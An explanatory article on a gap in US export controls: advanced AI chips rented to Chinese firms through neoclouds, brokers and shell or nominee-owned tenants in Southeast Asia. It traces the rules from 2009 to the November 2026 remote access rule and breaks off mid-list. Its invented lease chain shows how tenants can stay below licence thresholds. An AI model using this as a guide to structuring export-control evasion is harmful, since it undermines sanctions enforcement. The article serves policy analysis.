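# AI chips rented through companies with hidden owners: a gap in US export controls

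## AI chips, export licences and companies that rent out computing power

Advanced AI chips are processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models. US firms design most of the leading ones, and since October 2022 US export law has required a licence to send them to China. For years, however, the law did not specify who could rent them. Newer cloud companies and brokers buy or lease chips outside China and sell the computing power to others, and some of these companies have owners whom suppliers and officials struggle to identify. A Chinese firm that is barred from buying the chips may therefore still be able to use them over a network, in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. Since 19 November 2026 a US regulation, the remote access rule, has required licences for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

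Renting and smuggling are separate problems, although both can end with a Chinese company using American chips. *Diversion* is the physical movement of chips to a place or user for which they had no authorisation. Somebody has put them in a crate and, usually, lied on a form. *Remote access* is the use of chips over a network while they stay in the data centre. The chips can sit exactly where the export papers place them, and every line of the papers can be true. The agency in charge of both is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its stated purpose in November, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to bring remote access into line with the controls it already had on physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" is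 the current administration's official term for AI.)

### Why the US restricts the chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it to improve its output. Nearly all the arithmetic involved is multiplication and addition, and an AI chip does a great many multiplications at once. The H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, draws up to 700 watts and exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 900 gigabytes a second, according to its designer, Nvidia. The connection speed matters because a single chip is little use for training a large model, so operators wire hundreds or thousands together and run them as one machine.

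American officials mostly give military reasons for the restrictions. The remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the things that advanced models could support. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a wider effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, civilian as well as military.

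On either account, the US government wants to withhold computing power, and buying chips is only the usual way to get it. A model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is as capable as one trained on identical chips in Shanghai, so anyone who thinks the restrictions are worth having has some reason to worry about renting.

### Total processing performance

To decide which chips to control, BIS needs a measure of speed that works across designs. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

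TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. For example, a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800.

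The main threshold is also based on that score. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the most tightly controlled category. A second test covers small, dense chips, which fall in the same category with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough.

For the H100 the datasheet needs reading with care. In its faster version, the SXM, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, with an asterisk. The footnote on Nvidia's datasheet explains that the figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the multiplications by zero, and that the speed without it is half as high. BIS counts the speed without sparsity. So the calculation runs:

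3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations a second

1,979 × 8 bits = a TPP of 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same result (about 989.5 × 16), so an H100 scores more than three times the threshold. The score for a group of chips is the sum of their individual scores, according to a passage of the regulations on licence applications reprinted by the trade-law site CustomsMobile. A thousand H100s score about 15.8 million.

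### How an export licence works

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, whether a shipment needs a licence generally depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use.

Whether an export needs a licence depends first on the item. The H100 falls under entry 3A090 of the control list, and the controls also cover servers that contain H100s.

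Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. Advanced chips need one to go to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Since 19 November 2026 they also need one to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exclusion for companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation, had introduced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, but BIS never enforced it. In practice, before the November 2026 change, a seller could ship H100s to a Malaysian data centre without a licence, provided nothing about the user or the use required one.

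An export can need a licence because of who the end user is, wherever in the world that user is located. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies to which exports need a licence, and it usually refuses to grant one. A company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, also needs a licence to receive advanced chips, even at a site in a friendly country. This requirement is older than the remote access rule.

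The end use is what the recipient will do with the chips. The long-standing examples are military intelligence and work on weapons of mass destruction, and the remote access rule has added large-scale service to Chinese companies.

When a licence is necessary, the exporter applies and BIS decides together with other agencies. Their stated review policy can matter more than the licence requirement itself. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" the outcome is open. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, moved some exports to China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covered Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance (a TPP below 21,000), and only under certain conditions. It kept the presumption of denial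 for Chinese-headquartered companies at sites outside China. An exporter therefore had a better chance of getting a licence to send these chips to a Chinese company's site in Shenzhen than to the same company's site in Kuala Lumpur.

The licence conditions required the recipient to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, establishing who its customers were before serving them, and to keep unauthorised parties from logging in. The applicant also had to list remote users that were located in China or seven other places, or had ultimate parent companies there. BIS could demand all this because it was issuing a licence. When a shipment needed no licence, BIS had no application form on which to ask for this information.

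### Re-export, transfer and "knowledge"

US export controls still apply to goods after they leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export, under the Bureau's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment from one foreign country to another. A transfer within a country is a change of end user or end use without a border crossing. Morrison Foerster's lawyers mention a January 2026 case of such a transfer, in which a European company paid $1.5 million after its subsidiary in China passed chip-making items to a foundry on the Entity List without the items leaving China.

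US export controls can also cover chips that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology. Contract manufacturers in Asia make most of the chips at issue here.

Some of these requirements apply regardless of what a company knew. Others, including many of those on end use, apply only if it had "knowledge". The legal definition, reproduced by the New York University blog Compliance & Enforcement, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or, as a Bureau of Industry and Security page adds, from wilful avoidance of facts. The wording dates from 1996, but the law firm Morgan Lewis, in its *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center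 Projects* (2026), describes a July 2025 settlement with a $140 million penalty as the first to rest on a company's "reason to know".

Knowing about a violation can also put others at legal risk, such as a bank or a landlord. A provision called General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use or service an item while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen in connection with it.

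When a company's owner is well hidden, a seller may honestly not know that it needed a licence to supply that company. But ignorance is no defence if the seller saw warning signs and chose not to look further.

### Who does what in the rental business

A *neocloud* is a newer cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. A *compute broker* arranges or resells leases of computing power and may not own or run any chips itself. Both are *compute resellers*, a term for any company that passes computing power on to another customer.

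In a typical deal, the neocloud first orders servers, usually from a manufacturer that has built Nvidia's chips into them. It rarely pays the full price in cash. Lenders advance part of it, often with the servers or the expected rent as security, so they benefit when the machines are leased quickly and for a long term.

The servers then need a building with a great deal of power and cooling. Some neoclouds own one, but many rent space from a *host*, the company that owns the data-centre building and supplies space and power to whoever runs the chips. A host may own no chips and may be unable to see what the machines in its building are doing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* that such hosts may have assumed export controls were not much of a concern for them, and that this assumption may no longer be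 safe. The firm also notes that the exporter or re-exporter is responsible for seeking a licence, while recipients have a duty to prevent diversion.

Running the servers is a separate job, done by the neocloud's engineers or a contractor's. They install the software, create the accounts and keep the machines working, so they are best placed to see who connects.

The neocloud's customers lease chips for months or years. A customer may be a broker that rents the chips to others, and the person who logs in may work for a different company from the one that signed the lease. The host's agreement names the neocloud and the neocloud's lease names the broker, but neither has to name anyone further down the chain.

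### Owners on paper and owners in fact

A company's *beneficial owner* is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on the register. A *nominee* is a person or company that holds shares or a directorship on behalf of someone else. Using a nominee is not necessarily a sign of wrongdoing. Singapore, for instance, requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, and foreign owners commonly hire one. But when nominees are used, a company register can be accurate and still not name the person in charge.

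The *ultimate parent* is the company at the top of a chain of ownership, while the beneficial owner is a human being, and the two can be linked to different countries. Suppose a Chinese citizen living in Singapore owns a Singapore cloud company outright and runs it from there. The beneficial owner is Chinese, but no company in the chain has its headquarters in China, and the licence requirement depends on the location of headquarters. Under the remote access rule, data centres and chip exporters are supposed to check whether persons in D:5 countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers, but such ownership or control does not by itself trigger the licence requirement.

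### An invented chain

Suppose a company registered in the British Virgin Islands owns a neocloud in Singapore. The neocloud keeps 1,200 H100s in a host's data hall in Malaysia, and a broker leases 400 of them to each of three tenants. The tenants have different names and addresses, but one company headquartered in China owns all three. The ultimate owner of the British Virgin Islands company is unknown at the start.

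A regulator faced with this chain has three questions to answer:

1. Where are the chips?
2. Who controls the company that operates them?
3. Who uses the computing power?

An *end-use check*, a visit or inquiry, is the standard way to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be and are being used as the exporter said. Before a shipment, officials want to know whether the recipient exists at its stated address and could plausibly use the goods. Afterwards, they want to see the goods and hear what they are for. Such checks can expose diversion. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with sending AI chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Their California company, ALX Solutions, was founded 20 days after the licence requirement began. Morrison Foerster's account of the complaint includes a failed end-use check in Singapore.

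The hypothetical chain would probably pass an inspection. An inspector in the Malaysian hall could count 150 servers with eight H100s in each, match them to the shipping papers and find nothing missing, because no chips have been diverted. If the inspector asked for the customer list, it would show the broker's name.

The second question is who owns the neocloud. Answering it means searching company registers in Singapore and the British Virgin Islands and tracing any nominees listed there. This question has made Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, the best-known case in this field. The answer can change the legal position. If the British Virgin Islands company has a parent headquartered in China, the neocloud needed a licence to receive the chips, whoever its tenants were. If a Chinese individual owns that company rather than a Chinese firm, the headquarters test may not apply.

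A truthful answer to the second question, who owns the neocloud, doesn't answer the third, who uses its chips. The neocloud could belong to a Singaporean family with no ties to China, and the Chinese company would still be using all 1,200 chips. The remote access rule applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. The three tenants can use a total of 19.0 million. An official who traced only one of them to China would count 6.3 million and find the data centre below the threshold. Tracing a second tenant would bring the count to 12.7 million and put the data centre above it.

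## 2009 to January 2025: renting stays outside export law

In January 2025, none of the leases in that invented chain would have needed a US export licence, because of how BIS had answered a letter it received on 15 October 2008. The sender, unnamed in the published reply, described companies that had begun to sell computing capacity over the internet and asked how the EAR applied to them. BIS replied with an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the agency reads its rules on a particular set of facts. An advisory opinion is not a regulation, and BIS warned in this one that different facts might lead to different obligations, but it still settled the treatment of rented computing for almost eighteen years.

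### What BIS decided in 2009

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". When a customer rents a server, data travel to the machine and results travel back, but the machine stays where it is. BIS based its conclusion on the definition of an export and did not consider whether customers might use the capacity for something dangerous.

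Much of the letter deals with the limits of that conclusion. The EAR did not apply to publicly available software that a provider sent its customers for connecting to the service. Sending software that was not publicly available could be an export, as could providing unpublished manuals and technical help.

US persons did need a licence to perform a service that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS confirmed that this restriction applied to cloud providers. Export law could therefore already control services as well as shipments, but only when a US person knew that the service would assist work on one of these weapons. A cloud provider was unlikely to have that knowledge because, as the letter to BIS had explained, it cannot see which applications its customers run.

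The sender also asked BIS who exports the results of a computation. BIS reasoned that the user gets the main benefit from sending the results abroad, so the provider is not the exporter. But the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States, and the foreign user is abroad, so ordinarily nobody had an exporter's duty to screen the results.

The fourth answer shows that BIS did restrict remote access to some computers in 2009. A licence exception known as APP let exporters ship certain computers without a licence, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. China was not on the list. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud in which a user's work might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which. That reasoning was based on how clouds worked, and it fits the later rental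 of AI chips badly, because a tenant that leases 400 H100s for a year usually has 400 particular chips, and the operator knows which they are.

BIS also told the sender that a provider had no duty under the EAR to ask about a customer's nationality. It added that the Treasury Department's separate sanctions rules might require a licence for some countries or persons. Outside those sanctions and the weapons restriction, a provider could ask its customers nothing without breaking export law.

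BIS applied the same reasoning to software in November 2014, in what DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing on technology law, counted as its third advisory opinion on cloud services. *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with online stores whose customers run an application on the store's server instead of downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. The opinion also covered a class of encryption software subject to special restrictions on foreign government users. BIS wrote that, without an export, there was no basis for requiring a licence when a foreign government ran this software on a server in the United States.

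### Why the opinion mattered little before October 2022

Until 2022 most Chinese technology companies could buy the best American AI chips without a licence, so renting them abroad was a commercial choice and the licence exemption for renting mattered little. The main exceptions were companies on the Entity List. Sellers needed a licence to ship chips to them, but under the 2009 reasoning these companies could still rent chips without one.

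On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted the sale of advanced chips, and of computers containing them, to China as a whole. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restated the Bureau's aim of slowing China's development of weapons and surveillance systems. BIS expected Chinese organisations to use both advanced chips and "supercomputing capacity" to build AI models that would help with that development. Cloud companies rent out such capacity, but the controls applied to goods. When companies complained that the 2022 rule had taken effect too quickly, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

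Without any change to BIS's 2009 letter, a licence exemption that had mattered little now became the legal way for a Chinese company to use chips it could no longer buy. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), until November 2026 export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to places where shipping the same hardware would have required a licence.

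### The headquarters test

The 2022 controls also had a simpler gap. They depended on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could have chips delivered to a subsidiary in another country. BIS closed this gap with rules it issued in October 2023, which took effect on 17 November. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rules required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

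Three buyers in Singapore show how the headquarters test works. The first is a subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen, so the seller needs a licence. The second belongs to a British Virgin Islands holding company owned by the Shenzhen company. The seller still needs a licence, because the test is based on the buyer's ultimate parent, regardless of any companies in between. The third belongs to a Singaporean family and rents all its chips to the Shenzhen company. The seller needs no licence under this test, because the Shenzhen company neither receives the chips nor owns a stake in the buyer.

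A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to equip its own Malaysian subsidiary with 400 H100s, and BIS would probably have refused to grant one. But the company could rent 400 H100s from someone else in the same building without a licence. Both arrangements supply the same computing power, though only an owner can later move the chips to China.

The test also depended on the phrase "headquartered in". Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* points out that neither the EAR nor the new rules defined it, and that BIS had asked for public comments on it. It is obvious where a large industrial group is headquartered, but much less so for a company with a registered office in the Cayman Islands, a chief executive in Singapore and most of its engineers in Beijing.

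BIS knew that its rules did not cover renting. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023), the October 2023 rules did not fully address access to cloud services for developing AI models, and BIS asked for comments on this and other issues by 18 December. The same rules extended the chip controls to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but not Malaysia or Singapore. BIS said it would normally approve sales in the added countries to companies without a parent in an embargoed country.

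### A customer-identification rule that began with hacking

The first official attempt to make cloud companies identify their customers was aimed at foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, attacking American targets from them and moving on before investigators could get a court order. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. The Department asked for early comments that autumn and received 21. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 expanded the task to include resellers abroad and the training of large AI models.

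The result was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule of 29 January 2024. It concerned "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software of their choice. The proposal drew on the president's emergency economic powers and was not an export control, although it came from BIS. The programme responsible for it had come under BIS only in 2022, according to the announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). Commerce planned to put the rule in a separate part of its regulations, so renting would have stayed outside the EAR even if Commerce had finished it.

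Every US provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect at least:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- for a company, the place of incorporation and the names of its beneficial owners

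The provider would also record the internet addresses from which the customer logged in. It would then have to check documents or use other means to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Its program would have to state when it would refuse, restrict or close an account that failed the check. The provider would have to keep records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Commerce decided against requiring national identity numbers because it thought that would be too burdensome.

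If a provider established that a customer and all the customer's beneficial owners were US persons, the remaining requirements did not apply to that customer.

### Beneficial owners

The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. Providers would have to verify foreign beneficial owners the same way they verify customers, and require customers to report new beneficial owners.

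The 25 percent ownership test is easy to apply but also easy to avoid, since five people with 20 percent each all fall below it. The control test was meant to cover people who run a company while owning little of it, but Commerce had not settled what substantial control meant and asked for suggestions. Nominees are a harder problem for either test, because a passport check can confirm that the named owner exists and matches the photograph, but not whether they hold the shares for someone else.

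The proposal also did not match the chip controls. The headquarters test depends on where the company at the top of the ownership chain is headquartered, but the proposal required the names of people. Its minimum list did not include the parent company or the parent's headquarters. If a large Chinese company had many shareholders and no 25 percent owner, its subsidiary's form would name only whoever was judged to control it. A provider could have complied in full without knowing whether its customer had a Chinese parent.

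Commerce seems to have had brief checks in mind. It estimated that collecting and verifying the details of each new account would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39. That may be enough to check a person with a credit card or a company with an ordinary owner, but it would barely cover the cost of searching one offshore register.

### Resellers abroad and reports on AI training

A US provider could keep a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an equivalent identification program. The provider would have to collect information on each reseller's program every year, give Commerce the program within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed its failings. Commerce did not know how many companies this would affect. Providers treated the number of their foreign resellers as a business secret, so Commerce left it out of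 its cost estimate.

Commerce could say only that between 25 and 1,837 companies were directly subject to the rule. The lower figure covered the core American cloud providers. The upper figure also included every US telecommunications reseller, most of which probably did not resell cloud services.

These duties would have applied only to US providers and to foreign companies reselling their capacity. American resellers counted as providers, but Commerce proposed not to count providers' foreign subsidiaries, after companies argued that including them would exceed the executive order. A Singapore neocloud would have had to identify its customers if it resold capacity rented from an American company, but would have had no duties if it bought its own servers.

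The requirement to report AI training came from President Biden's order. A provider with "knowledge" of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks would have to tell Commerce within 15 days. The proposal defined "knowledge" much as the EAR does. The report would include the customer's name and ultimate beneficial owner, the estimated number of operations in the training run, its start and end dates, the chip model and the security around the finished AI model. Foreign resellers would report to their US provider, which would pass the reports on. Commerce left the technical definition of a large model to later notices, so the proposal contained no threshold.

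In one of the Department's worked examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in a third company's building. The American company has to report, and the host does not.

### What the critics said, and what happened to the rule

Even in 2021 some commenters thought identity checks would fail because serious hackers were skilled enough to get round them. Others accepted the checks but worried about the cost, or about conflict with European privacy law. Companies warned that the related power to block customers from particular countries would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States. This last objection is also strong for AI chips, because a duty confined to American providers gives a tenant with something to hide a reason to choose a foreign neocloud, which may run the same Nvidia chips.

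Trade associations filed further objections in April 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted separate rules for the two executive orders, and preferred abuse-deterrence programmes to identity checks. The proposal already offered an exemption to providers with such a programme, which would look for signs of malicious activity and respond to them. The Chamber's approach has some merit against hacking, because an attack looks different from ordinary use. It works less well for the chip controls, because a Chinese company's training run can look exactly like anyone else's, and only the customer's identity gives the US government a reason to object.

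i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade association of companies that run internet infrastructure, argued that providers should be able to rely on a customer's own certification about its AI models. Providers who cannot see inside a customer's workload do have a real difficulty in reporting on it. But the customer with most to hide is also the one with most reason to sign a false certificate. At best the certificate would help prosecutors afterwards.

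The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the proposal seems to have stopped there. *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, lists it as "processing consultation", the stage it reached that day. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted. There is no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, including its instruction to require the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. The proposal therefore never placed US cloud providers under a general duty to identify their foreign customers.

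### Approving data centres in advance

In September 2024, BIS opened its long-running "validated end user" programme to data centres. Under the programme, BIS vetted a foreign buyer once, and exporters could then ship approved goods to that buyer without a separate licence each time. Data centre applicants had to describe their ownership, customers and security, and accept visits by US officials.

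This gave BIS a chance to learn about a data centre's tenants as well as its owners, which an ordinary sale to Malaysia did not. But the programme was voluntary, and the reason to join was relief from licensing. A data centre in the United Arab Emirates needed licences for its chips, so it had a good reason to apply. One in Malaysia did not need them in 2024, so it had little to gain from showing its customer list to the US government.

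The AI Diffusion Rule of 13 January 2025 would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country. The trade-law site Trade Compliance Resource Hub sets out its main parts. Exporters could ship without a licence to 18 allied countries. Most other countries would each get an allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Data-centre companies could also seek approval as validated end users. A "universal" validated end user had to have its headquarters and ultimate parent in the United States or one of the 18 allies, and could build in many countries, subject to limits on where it put its computing power. A "national" one could come from any country except Macau and those in Group D:5, but faced limits on the amount of computing power.

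This would have made ownership and approval routine concerns for cloud companies. A neocloud that wanted a large cluster in Malaysia would have needed a licence or validated status, and BIS could have attached conditions to either.

The rule also covered what a customer could take away from renting chips. It created a control on the *weights*, the numbers a model acquires in training, of the most advanced closed AI models. Sending abroad the weights of such a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would require a licence, even for some models trained outside the United States. Because weights can be transmitted, BIS could control them without calling the rental itself an export.

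This control came with a warning to cloud providers. If a provider helped to train such a model for a company based outside the United States and the 18 allies, or with a parent outside them, BIS would treat this as a red flag that the customer might export the weights without a licence and that the provider might then have aided a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. In 2009 BIS had told providers that they were not the exporters of their customers' results and need not ask about nationality, but it now expected them to ask a very small class of customers about their headquarters and plans.

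Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and BIS announced shortly before then that it would not enforce it.

### The example chain under the law of January 2025

In January 2025, US export law required a licence for the first step in the hypothetical chain, the sale of 1,200 H100s to the Singapore neocloud, only if the British Virgin Islands company had a parent headquartered in China. A seller who applied could expect a refusal. The seller might have been unable to find out whether the company had such a parent, and so whether it could legally make the sale without a licence.

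The host in Malaysia needed no licence to supply space and power, though it could be liable if it knew the original sale had been unlawful. Neither the neocloud's lease to the broker nor the broker's leases to the three tenants were exports, and the EAR did not require either company to ask who owned its customers. The Chinese company that owned all three tenants could use all 1,200 chips, or 19.0 million TPP, without anyone in the chain needing a licence for that use.

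The Diffusion Rule would have changed less here than its scale suggests. Its exception for small orders allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The neocloud's order would have qualified if the company bought directly and neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Under the exception, the recipient was the company that owned the chips, so its tenants did not count. The warning about model training would not have applied either, because 1,200 H100s running nonstop at full 16-bit speed would take about two years and eight months to perform 10^26 operations, and real training runs are well below full speed.

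The proposed customer-identification rule would have missed the chain because a foreign neocloud was renting out its own machines. If an American company had instead owned the chips and leased them to the same broker, the broker, as a foreign reseller, would have had to identify the three tenants and their beneficial owners. A careful clerk might have noticed the same names on all three files, but the identity checks would not have required the broker to turn the tenants away. The broker would also have kept the files. Each year Commerce would have received a description of the broker's procedures and the number of customers the broker had failed to verify, but not a list of those it had verified. Commerce would have learned the tenants' names if investigators requested them, or if one of the tenants trained a model large enough to report.

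## 2023 to 2025: how chains of leases hide owners and users

Between 2023 and 2025, each company in a chain of leases kept records about its own supplier and customer. Keeping these records separate was normal business practice, and US export law did not require anyone to combine them. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with China, called American restrictions on using advanced chips through the cloud "non-existent". A company that asked about its customers' customers had to rely largely on what its customers chose to tell it.

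### What each company can see

In the example chain, a Singapore neocloud keeps 1,200 H100s in a Malaysian host's building, and a broker leases them to three tenants that belong to one Chinese company.

The seller of the servers deals only with the neocloud. It can confirm that the neocloud exists, check its name against the Entity List, and ask about its parent company and its plans. When the servers ship, the broker and the tenants may not have signed anything yet. Most of what the seller learns comes from the buyer, who may lie. In October 2024 a company called Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. According to The Wire China, a man named Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the chips were for an end user in the United States, but the actual buyer was a company in Shenzhen. That was a case of diversion, but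 the neocloud in the example would not need to lie about the chips, because it could truthfully say that they would stay in Malaysia and that it planned to rent them out.

Chip factories also have trouble identifying who will end up with the chips they make. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made nearly three million components of an AI processor for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm. According to the House committee, Sophgo ordered them as its own product and then diverted them to Huawei, which was under a strict US export ban.

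A seller can set stricter conditions than the law does. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). But a cloud company can apply such a quota only as far as it knows who its customers are. The neocloud in the example has one customer, the broker. If the broker is Singaporean, the neocloud could report in good faith that none of its revenue comes from China.

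The host measures power, cooling and rack space. At 700 watts each, 1,200 H100s can draw up to 840 kilowatts, and the host's meters register that load whoever is using the chips. A heavy, steady load might suggest a long training run, but the host can't tell from it whose model is being trained.

The neocloud's engineers can record each connection, but accounts held by a broker are in the broker's name. Shenzhen University spent about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) to use A100s and H100s on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, through an intermediary called Yunda Technology, according to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. The university could not have imported the chips without a licence, but renting them was generally lawful.

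Login records can still help link the three tenants. If their employees connect from one office, the same internet address will appear in each tenant's records, and the neocloud may be the only company that holds all of them. The address is weaker evidence of nationality, because a Chinese company's engineers can work from another country.

The broker knows the tenants' names, but a name may be that of a shell company, which is registered but does little or no business. In a Florida smuggling case, prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front for shipping chips to China. Prosecutors told the court that the scheme sent 400 A100s there between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The case was about diversion, but a tenant can use a front company too.

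The broker in the example could look up who owns its three tenants. A short search would find the Chinese company if the registers list it as their shareholder, but if nominees hold the shares, the search would probably end with the nominees. The broker also has a reason not to look, because it may lose a customer if it finds a problem.

An inspector in the data hall can count the servers and note their serial numbers. The count is good evidence of where the machines are that day, though they can be moved afterward, and it can expose a buyer that has no room for what it bought. In an indictment quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), US prosecutors allege that one company could not have stored or used as many servers as it bought from the American manufacturer Supermicro. But nothing on a server identifies the neocloud's beneficial owner or the person who is logged in.

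Some visits are meant to check that equipment is properly installed. Epoch AI cites an account of a broker's order for a Chinese appliance company that, at $120 million, was so large that Nvidia required an on-site inspection for this purpose.

### Who holds the missing evidence

Records that would answer all three of the regulator's questions probably exist, but different companies hold them.

| Question | Records that would help | Who holds them |
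|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Serial numbers from the sale, matched to a count in the hall; power readings over time | Server manufacturer, operator, host |
| Who controls the operator? | Share registers; agreements with nominees; loan contracts and guarantees; approvals of large payments | Company registries, firms that supply nominees, lenders, banks |
| Who uses the computing power? | Leases and subleases; account and login records; payments traced to their source | Operator, broker, tenants, banks |

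A loan file may contain more information about who owns or controls a company than the company register does. A lender that advances most of the price of 150 servers has good reason to find out who that person is, and may ask them for a guarantee.

Payment records can help with the third. If one Chinese company pays the rent for all three tenants, a bank could connect them without seeing a lease. In the ALX Solutions smuggling case, the money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China rather than from the stated end users, according to the House committee. But banks owe their customers confidentiality. Many of the records in a chain like this one are also outside the United States, so American officials may need a foreign government's help to get them.

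### Leases that journalists have uncovered

Most of what the public knows about actual leases comes from newspapers and their unnamed sources. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy research institute, counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. It added that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing power in contracts of five to seven years, and that such rentals were neither secret nor illegal at the time.

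**Engineers in Malaysia, March 2025.** The Wall Street Journal first reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models back to China. AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) gives the official replies. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. It said servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, but circumventing export controls was illegal. China's foreign ministry said Beijing required Chinese companies to follow local law and opposed forcing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China.

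On these facts, the chips were rented, and none were diverted. The data and models were to cross borders while the chips stayed in Malaysia, and under the 2009 opinion, using the chips this way was not an export. An operator that screened customers by login location could have missed these users because they were in Malaysia too.

**INF Tech and Indosat, Indonesia.** INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, gained the use of about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in Jakarta. Fudzilla sets out the chain that the Wall Street Journal had traced:

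1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server manufacturer in Silicon Valley. Inspur, a Chinese company under US restrictions for suspected military supercomputing, owned part of Aivres.
2. In mid-2024 Aivres sold 32 racks of servers, worth about $100 million, to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications group.
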